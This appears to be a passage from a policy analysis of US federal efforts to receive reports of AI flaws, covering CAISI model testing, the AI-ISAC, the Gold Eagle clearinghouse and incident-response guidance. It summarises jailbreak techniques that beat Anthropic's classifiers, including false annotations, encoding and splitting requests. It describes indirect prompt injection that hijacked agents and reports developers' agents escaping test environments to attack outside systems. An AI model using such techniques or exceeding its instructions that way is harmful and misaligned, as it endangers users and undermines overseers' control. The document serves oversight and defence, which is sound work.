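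IT-ISAC added that the government could share intelligence about AI threats immediately, through trusted two-way procedures that already existed. IT-ISAC had its own forums on AI threats, and the centers exchanged information through a national council. Centers that served a single sector also knew how a given threat would affect their members.

IT-ISAC has an interest in this because a new center could compete with it for members and federal attention. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks in which criminals use AI. A bank that receives a convincing fake email needs about the same help whether a person or a model wrote it, and the banks' own ISAC can provide that help.

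The argument is weaker for flaws in AI systems, which IT-ISAC barely discussed. If a hospital finds a flaw in its email assistant, it can tell the health sector's ISAC, which can alert the other centers. But only the assistant's developer can say which versions have the flaw, which other products share it and when a repair will be ready. A center organized around AI could put the developer in direct contact with customers in every sector. Existing centers could do this too if enough developers joined them, so the case for a new one depends partly on which companies would take part.

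Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Its examples of vulnerabilities include jailbreaks as well as data poisoning, so the agreement is clearer than the Plan about flaw B. It would let one member developer warn another about a prompt, but it isn't a public channel, so a hospital or a bank would need some other way to find out.

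### A draft memo in February 2026

On January 14, 2026, six months after the Plan's release, Kratsios appeared before a subcommittee of the House Science Committee to discuss progress. The committee's briefing for the hearing listed concrete steps on research laboratories and computing resources but only restated the Plan's recommendations on infrastructure security and incident response. Because the committee oversees NIST but not DHS, this is weak evidence of inaction at DHS and stronger evidence of inaction at NIST.

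Three weeks later Nick Andersen, then CISA's top official for cybersecurity, gave the fullest public account of the AI-ISAC so far. "It's a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through," he told reporters on February 3, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. That meant officials were circulating a draft and had not yet chosen among several options. He didn't know of a timeline.

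He was worried about duplication, much as IT-ISAC had been. At the event covered in CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*, he explained that the government didn't want to build something too similar to what private companies already had, or to work in parallel with industry instead of together. He also wanted to get the relationship right early, so that companies wouldn't feel they needed a separate group later. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was almost a year old by then, but the reports of his remarks don't mention it.

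Andersen said the open question was how to balance government and industry leadership. That balance would affect which flaws the center accepted. A center run mainly by DHS would probably follow CISA's playbook, which excludes AI safety, while developers might prefer to include jailbreaks, as they had in their own agreement. The public descriptions of the options don't cover which flaws the center would accept.

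CISA was also losing some of its ability to set up such arrangements. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026) reports that a witness at an April hearing warned that the agency could not establish information-sharing agreements without its Stakeholder Engagement Division. The division had supported the advisory council that DHS abolished in March 2025, and the council's promised replacement had still not appeared.

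### ANCHOR-CI and the AI-ISAC

DHS announced a replacement council, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), in a filing for publication on July 1, 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that CISA manages the council and appoints its members from industry, trade associations, state and local governments and elsewhere. The council's initial term is two years, which the secretary of homeland security may extend.

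Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four kinds of council:

- Sector councils bring together companies and officials from one established sector.
- Cross-sector councils deal with threats and dependencies that affect several sectors.
- Industry councils are for industries that span sectors or don't fit the traditional ones.
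- Regional councils handle risks in a particular part of the country.

AI developers could plausibly form an industry council, and a cross-sector council could take up a flaw in a model that many sectors use. Neither would amount to an AI-ISAC, because the councils meet to discuss threats and advise DHS, whereas an ISAC sends its members warnings as needed. If a hospital learned that a certain prompt made its AI assistant reveal patient records, an ISAC could warn other hospitals the same day, while a council could recommend how hospitals and developers should handle the next such case.

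Council members can speak in private because DHS exempted ANCHOR-CI from the law on open advisory committees. CyberScoop calls this a key difference from the old council, though that council had also met privately. The loss of legal protection may be a more important difference. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the old council protected participants from liability and that the filing for the new one omits those protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had relied on the protections to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

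The 2015 Information Sharing Act can fill part of that gap for security information. But it would not protect a developer that told a council its model tends to recommend harmful doses, so the developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against disclosing this.

July 2026 was also the month by which Kratsios had expected agencies to carry out the Plan. DHS does not appear to have committed to a date for the AI-ISAC by then, or to have announced its launch by December. The government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find, but the Plan gave the AI-ISAC a different task.

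### The guidance and the response playbooks

It is unclear whether DHS has issued its guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities or CISA has revised its response playbooks. DHS was working on separate guidance for assessing AI risks in infrastructure sectors, which GAO, Congress's auditor, had recommended improving. As of February 2026, the estimated completion date for that work was March 31, 2027. That guidance covers how to judge risks in advance, not how to repair a vulnerable AI system or respond to an attack on one.

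There are more signs of activity on incident response. In May 2026, NIST staff presented their plans for guidance on AI incidents. The council of federal chief information security officers, who would have to follow any revised playbooks, set up a working group on AI security governance. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said in October that one purpose was to make sure agencies had "the requisite framework to govern these systems", according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. The council was also preparing its second governmentwide exercise in incident response. Duffy's remarks suggest that the officers still considered their framework unfinished fifteen months after the Plan, whether or not the playbooks had been revised.

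### The task force and reports of safety incidents

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. It was to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The AI-ISAC was supposed to connect some of the same organizations under DHS's leadership, but CISA, the part of DHS with the most experience of this work, had no visible role in the task force. A month later, CISA still had no visible role, and experts warned that without it the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

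The task force may take up kinds of reporting that the Plan left out. At its November 12 meeting, vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how infrastructure companies might disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* relies on a statement from an administration spokesperson, who gave no date for the standards.

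Neither the statement nor the Plan defines a "safety incident". The meeting followed several cases in which developers' own AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Some developers disclosed these cases only weeks or months later. Standards written with those cases in mind would probably cover flaw D, at least when the agent belongs to a developer. It is unclear whether they would also cover a jailbreak or a harmful dose of medicine, because the task force has not yet published a definition.

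## September 2025 onward: model testing and security guidance at CAISI and NIST

The AI Action Plan left harmful model behavior mostly to government testers and buyers, and from September 2025 some of the testers' findings became public. CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, tested American and Chinese models and found jailbreaks, hijacked agents and political propaganda as well as conventional security vulnerabilities. The government could therefore learn of some harmful behavior without a reporting channel, but CAISI decided what to look for and seems to have had no procedure for receiving reports of what other people noticed. In October 2026, federal agencies named offices where developers could voluntarily report agents that misbehaved without an attacker's involvement.

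### Agreements with five developers

CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, so its access depends on agreements. It signed the first two, memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called AISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would get major new models before and after their release. It would research their capabilities and safety risks with the developers and suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

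In May 2026, a month before the administration's voluntary pre-release review, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

NIST's public description of the work narrowed between the two announcements. In 2024 NIST promised safety research "across a range of risk areas", while in 2026 it emphasized national security and international competition in AI. Weapons jailbreaks fit both descriptions, but biased career advice fits only the 2024 one.

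NIST said in May 2026 that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and testers can't measure that ability while the model refuses. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings. Any changes the developer then makes to its product are voluntary, according to NIST.

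By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not list the models tested or the flaws found, or say how many evaluations led a developer to make changes.

### ChatGPT Agent and Claude's safeguards

The most detailed public accounts of these tests come from the companies. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

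The main American contribution described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. CAISI had early access and attacked the released version in July, finding two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

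CAISI's testers at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because other protections would block them. The testers then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking (indirect prompt injection against an agent), and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI immediately reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

This is close to flaw A, the email assistant that runs an attacker's code. It also supports both sides of CISA's old argument about whether AI is just software. The testers found the two weaknesses through conventional security testing but needed an AI-specific technique to exploit them. A team that knew only conventional security or only AI might have dismissed the problem.

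OpenAI's post also covers jailbreaks for biological weapons, but UK AISI did that testing. It began in May 2025 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI saw them, so the post is poor evidence that reports of these jailbreaks reached the US government.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations with its Claude models for jailbreaks. Government testers got past early versions by adding false annotations, encoding harmful requests and splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a strong one. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and rebuilt part of its safeguards in response to one, but it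 didn't say how long the repairs took or which institute made which findings.

Anthropic called all of these weaknesses vulnerabilities, a word DeepSeek had refused to use for a jailbreak five months earlier. Anthropic didn't need to settle whether the word applied before fixing its classifiers, because the testers were already working with the engineers responsible.

CAISI's own account was much shorter. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, which NIST published on September 25, 2025, credited the center's research with concrete security improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. It described CAISI's task as protecting the private sector from "AI security risks, including malicious cyber actors" and didn't mention jailbreaks, although the government had helped test safeguards against harmful output.

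### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published far more about Chinese models. The Action Plan had told it to evaluate them, and on September 30, 2025, it released its findings on three models from DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Most of the 19 measured ability. Three of the findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concern the kinds of flaws that someone might report:

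- Agent hijacking: agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- Jailbreaks: with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American comparison models complied with 8%.
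- Political narratives: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The first and third findings are ratios, which can make a small difference look large. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the underlying rates. In one hijacking task, R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, so the absolute gap was also large. The rates were lower on political questions, where V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

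Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department had an interest in that conclusion and chose which models to compare, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as a product of presentation.

CAISI measured how often a technique worked and announced the result as a comparison between products. A business could use that comparison to choose a model, but NIST's announcement didn't include advice on fixes or mention any private notice to DeepSeek. CERT/CC, by contrast, had notified developers of two jailbreaks before publishing them that April.

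The political test is the closest that CAISI came to testing for flaw C, the bad answer to an ordinary question. Such an answer can occur without an attack on the model, even when its servers are secure. One bad answer proves little, but CAISI asked many questions (190, according to the security news site iHLS) and compared the rates of bad answers across models. The same method would work for discriminatory career advice or harmful doses of medicine, if CAISI were told to look for them.

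### Later evaluations

CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI did not run the same tests each time, or at least did not publish results for the same tests.

| Chinese model | Results published | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks | Political narratives |
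|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the matches found in Chinese. People who use a model in other languages are well placed to notice such differences, but they had no federal office to report them to.

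NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only ability and cost. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. The published results don't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the previous year's weak safeguards.

The summer evaluation, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), tested safeguards in the most depth. CAISI set up a simulated office in which the model handled emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions. It tried 31 public hijacking attacks and used the best for each situation, but none worked. It also ran an automated system that continually generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones.

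To test resistance to jailbreaks, CAISI used 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks and chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, since a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

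The model was much less cautious when a request didn't sound malicious. It never refused in ten tasks that required writing working exploits for known vulnerabilities. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. Neither weakness would have appeared in a jailbreak report, because a user wouldn't need a jailbreak to take advantage of it.

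CAISI ran the Chinese models without outside safeguards, as a business would if it installed them itself, and tested the American models with their usual filters on. The comparison therefore reflects how people would probably use each product and doesn't isolate the models. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its training to refuse. A reporting channel would have limited effect on such models, because even if Z.ai corrected the flaw in a new version, it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

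### What CAISI stopped publishing

GLM-5.2 appears to be the last model for which CAISI published an evaluation in 2026. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun to ask why. By then the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

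The center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. According to two unnamed former officials, the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Neither outcome was visible by November.

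Some of the center's work still became public. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The results are useful information about harmful model behavior, but a company published them, as with the findings on ChatGPT Agent and Claude.

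In November the center also asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" is the added ability a model gives someone. The center was still advising others on how to test models, but the public could no longer read the center's own test results.

### Testing compared with a reporting channel

Government testing and reporting channels can both uncover a weapons jailbreak. But officials choose what the government tests, so testers are unlikely to find a flaw they have no reason to look for. A reporting channel can catch such flaws because it relies on what users, researchers or victims have noticed.

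CAISI has much of the skill that a federal channel for reports of AI flaws would need. If a nurse reported that a chatbot kept getting a dose wrong, CAISI's staff could check in an afternoon by asking the chatbot the question a few hundred times. They also know whom to call at the five developers that have signed agreements. But none of CAISI's published evaluations tests medical advice, and the center has no stated duty to act on her report.

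Flaws that outsiders discover can still reach CAISI through developers. Anthropic shared its documented vulnerabilities with government testers, and these may include some that outside researchers had reported to the company. This route requires the developer to accept a report, record it and decide to share it. It doesn't help when the developer ignores the finder, as xAI did when Barton-Cooper wrote to the company about chemical weapons instructions.

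CAISI also helped to analyze the results of a public competition to hijack AI agents. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the contest, run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which more than 400 people targeted agents based on 13 leading models. They made more than 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI was to receive the data, including the strategies that participants had used.

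This event came closer than CAISI's own tests to letting outsiders report what they know. But the organizers limited it to hijacking, and like the hackathon proposed in the Action Plan, it was a single event rather than a permanent channel for reports.

The contest data also suggest that a flaw in one model often affects others. Some families of attacks worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. If CAISI finds an attack that beats a well-protected model and tells only that model's developer, the companies it doesn't tell may be the most exposed.

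### The arguments for private exchange

Secrecy helped the testers. Anthropic let them see unreleased safeguards, internal documents and its classifiers' scores for each message, and supplied models without safeguards for comparison. Few companies would give the public that much access, because it would also help attackers. Anthropic reported daily contact with the government teams at critical times and argues that testers find subtler flaws through long collaboration than through a single evaluation.

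OpenAI's quick repair is another argument for sharing flaws privately. An attack that can take over a user's session is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and the public gains little from reading about it a day earlier. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer that expected immediate publication might also stop providing models.

The drawback of private testing is that the public depends on what the companies choose to describe. OpenAI and Anthropic published examples that ended in repairs or improvements, but readers can't tell whether CAISI found other problems that the companies didn't fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" overlooks CAISI's work, but the criticism is nearly right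 for most people, since they can't read that work.

The case for secrecy mostly concerns when to publish and how much detail to include. It doesn't justify refusing reports from outsiders, since CERT/CC already accepts reports from anyone and keeps them private while the flaws are fixed. Anthropic argues for both expert testing and public reward programs, because reward programs bring in many reports from a wide range of people.

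A better objection to an open inbox at CAISI is that the center is small. With $10 million a year, it might have to cut testing to sort complaints, and the two jobs call for different staff. That would favor placing the inbox at CERT/CC or elsewhere and sending CAISI only the cases that need its expertise.

### Guidance on security and incidents

Meanwhile, NIST was writing more guidance, mostly about security. It released a draft cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025 and worked on overlays that adapt its general security controls to AI systems. In 2026 CAISI asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. A researcher could respond to such a request by describing a type of weakness, but these consultations don't pass reports to developers.

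The work on incidents went further beyond security. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, attended by more than 400 people, participants identified gaps in incident reporting and wanted common formats for reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed contracts that would require vendors to notify customers of incidents, which NIST had suggested two years earlier in its Generative AI Profile.

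After the workshop, NIST planned to study what information people need to share about AI incidents and to update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cyber incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the same split that NIST staff had presented in May, between attacks on AI and harm from misuse or malfunction. A possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. This could eventually give a hospital a procedure for dealing with a chatbot's harmful advice, but NIST had not committed to writing Part B.

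### A place to report agents that exceed their instructions

The most important change for reporting came on October 16, 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST presented them as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation about incident response, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

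The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These constraints may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies' examples, as listed in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, include unauthorized payments and unauthorized control of physical equipment.

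Flaw D, the agent that deletes a supplier's files, had been hard to classify from the start, but it fits this definition well because nobody told the agent to use the supplier's password and it went beyond its task. Flaw A doesn't fit, because an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed. The company could still report that attack to CISA under the playbook. The definition also excludes a weapons jailbreak, since a user asked for the answer, and a wrong dose given in reply to an ordinary question.

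The ninth practice is to notify the government. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organizations should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA and voluntarily tell CAISSI and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near misses. They should also coordinate with affected parties and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible. CISA had excluded AI safety from its playbook in January 2025, but it helped write this guidance, under which a developer could report dangerous behavior that no attacker had caused.

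The new arrangement still serves a narrow set of reporters. The agencies wrote the practices for training and evaluation, and said only that the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. A developer whose agent deletes a supplier's files during a test has somewhere to report it, but the practices may not apply to an accounting firm whose agent does the same in everyday use. The supplier, who may be the first to notice, would have to complain to the agent's operator or report an ordinary cyber incident to CISA.

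Legal protection for reporting is also uncertain. The 2015 Information Sharing Act probably wouldn't cover a report of an unauthorized payment that breached no security control. A developer's lawyers might therefore be most reluctant to report incidents that don't look like hacking, and the agencies could not remove that legal risk with voluntary guidance.

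## June to December 2026: the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and planned notices of jailbreaks

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary government review of models with advanced hacking abilities before their release and a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, began taking reports in July. It handles vulnerabilities that AI models find in software, not flaws in the models themselves. That summer, AI agents from several developers broke into outside systems, and in October the White House was planning for the government to receive notices of jailbreaks as well as hacks. As of December 4, the White House does not appear to have published any rules for those notices.

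### A voluntary review before release

In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks of their advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask for a decision while it is building a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

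A draft of the order asked for up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products down. The 30 days in the signed version end at the release to trusted partners, which may come some time before the public release.

Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that vulnerabilities and ways to abuse models might be detected earlier, but warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models or the review is too short.

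Unlike Biden's reporting duty, the review is voluntary. Biden required developers to send in the results of tests they had run, on subjects that included biological weapons. Under Trump's order, officials get the model itself but assess only its cyber capabilities. A model would qualify for review by being very capable at hacking, so being easy to jailbreak for weapons instructions would not be enough. Officials might still come across jailbreaks during their 30 days. The order lets them share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't direct them to warn other developers about a particular prompt.

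### How Gold Eagle handles a report

Section 2(d) of the order gave Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, NSA and CISA and in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is responsible for coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, so that organizations don't unknowingly search the same code. It must also find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which repairs come first, and help distribute the patches.

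Officials announced Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. Treasury houses it, with support from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle is meant to handle the volume of vulnerability reports. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find vulnerabilities quickly, and open-source developers, many of them volunteers, told Cybersecurity Dive that they were overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of which were surprisingly accurate.

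Early accounts differ on where a finder should send a report. At the launch briefing, officials presented CERT/CC's VINCE platform as the core of the program and open to anyone. Two weeks later the law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), described Gold Eagle as a separate platform that passes selected reports to VINCE. CISA's account in August, as summarized in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, is closer to the second version. On that account, a report would travel roughly as follows:

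1. A finder submits a vulnerability that an AI model has discovered.
2. Gold Eagle's software helps check whether the vulnerability is real and whether someone has already reported it.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE.
4. Analysts rank the case by urgency, contact the vendor and arrange a repair and an advisory in the usual way.
5. Vendors, infrastructure operators and federal agencies get the confirmed information and advice on what to fix first.

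Suppose three companies use their AI models to search for flaws in the same open-source program, which many water utilities use, and all three find the same vulnerability. Without a clearinghouse, the program's one or two maintainers might receive three long reports and have to work out that they describe the same problem. Gold Eagle should combine the reports into one confirmed case and tell the utilities once there is a patch.

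The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also quotes CISA's advice to keep using VINCE, rather than Gold Eagle, for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". CISA says an organization under attack should likewise report through the existing incident channels.

Little is known about how much anyone uses Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities from several industries. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that its value was unclear and that there was little public information about it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, wanted the government to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The agencies do not appear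 to have published a baseline or a count of reports and patches since then.

### Flaws found by AI and flaws in AI

Gold Eagle takes in what CISA calls "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which means reports of vulnerabilities that someone found using AI. The vulnerable product doesn't have to contain AI. It can be a router, a payroll system or a hospital's scheduling software.

AI products are software too, so some AI flaws are also software flaws. Flaw A, the email assistant that runs an attacker's code, would probably qualify for Gold Eagle if a model found it, since the assistant's maker can repair the program around the model. The same goes for a vulnerability in the open-source tools that companies use to run models. Flaw D, the agent that deletes a supplier's files, might lead to a report about the exposed password or the agent's permissions, but Gold Eagle has no evident use for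 a report that the agent exceeded its instructions.

Flaw B, the jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, is a poor fit because there is usually no patch to distribute to infrastructure operators. Flaw C, the discriminatory or dangerous answer to an ordinary question, doesn't fit at all. The legal basis that CISA cites for its disclosure work is similarly limited. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes a statute that lets the agency receive information about security vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, "for a cybersecurity purpose". Under that statute, a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it helps someone defeat a security control, the same test that the 2015 Information Sharing Act uses.

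The FLARE-AI website, which appeared in the same month as Gold Eagle, does roughly what the term "AI clearinghouse" suggests. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent body, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report an AI flaw often tell only one vendor and don't check whether others have the same weakness. FLARE-AI can pass a report to CERT/CC, whose staff can then look for the flaw in other vendors' products. McIlvenny said the staff can also issue CVE numbers for such flaws, although CERT/CC listed none in its two jailbreak notes of 2025.

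An AI-found hole in a router may therefore reach VINCE through Gold Eagle, while a jailbreak may reach it through FLARE-AI or directly from its finder. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* calls for the product, the version if known, a technical description with a proof of concept if possible, and the conditions necessary for an attack. Someone with a jailbreak can provide all of that, but a nurse who has noticed that a chatbot keeps getting a dose wrong would be unable to answer the question about an attack.

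The form also lets researchers use a pseudonym and ask CERT/CC not to give vendors their contact details, which could suit those who fear losing an account with an AI developer. Researchers with a VINCE account can follow the status of their report and perhaps help with the coordination.

### CISA's separate platform

According to a notice above CERT/CC's form, CISA then planned to move its own cases to a new platform, VINCE-NT, which would launch on September 17, 2026. After November 17, anyone who expected CISA to act on a report would have to submit it there. People could still contact CERT/CC and use the older VINCE portal.

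CERT/CC's copy of the notice still had the heading "VINCE-NT Launching Soon" on November 30, so the page is poor evidence of whether CISA kept to its dates. If the split went ahead, it matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary vulnerabilities, because CERT/CC had accepted jailbreaks case by case, while CISA uses a narrower definition of a vulnerability and excludes AI safety from its playbook. Finders didn't need to know about these differences when the two organizations shared a portal. With separate portals, someone who sends a weapons jailbreak to CISA, the better-known of the two, could be refused even though CERT/CC might have taken the case.

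The notice also doesn't say where Gold Eagle would send its cases after the split. In August, CISA described the cases as opening in VINCE, which it called its primary disclosure tool.

### Doubts about capacity and trust

The most practical objection to Gold Eagle is a shortage of analysts. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC didn't have the funding for enough analysts to run a program of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months. Software can sort reports, but somebody still has to persuade a vendor to answer. Jailbreak reports could be delayed too, because they go to the same small group of analysts and take extra work to judge. An analyst choosing between a security flaw in a power company's equipment and a prompt that jailbreaks several chatbots will reasonably start with the equipment.

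Experts disagreed about which parts of the clearinghouse were useful. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought concern about invalid reports was "probably a bit outdated", since organizations had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. But he thought the government had an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. Moussouris doubted that Gold Eagle could coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

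Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in at all. By then, industry had started several hubs, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Some of the experts have a stake in this, most obviously Lorenc, but he expected to work alongside Gold Eagle and thought people would use it for flaws that needed national coordination. The argument for leaving the job to industry is much weaker for harmful model behavior, because most leading developers still refused reports of jailbreaks in August 2026.

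Moussouris also worried that a single database of unpatched vulnerabilities is an obvious target for foreign governments and criminals, who could get everything in one break-in. A federal collection of working weapons jailbreaks would be at least as tempting to them.

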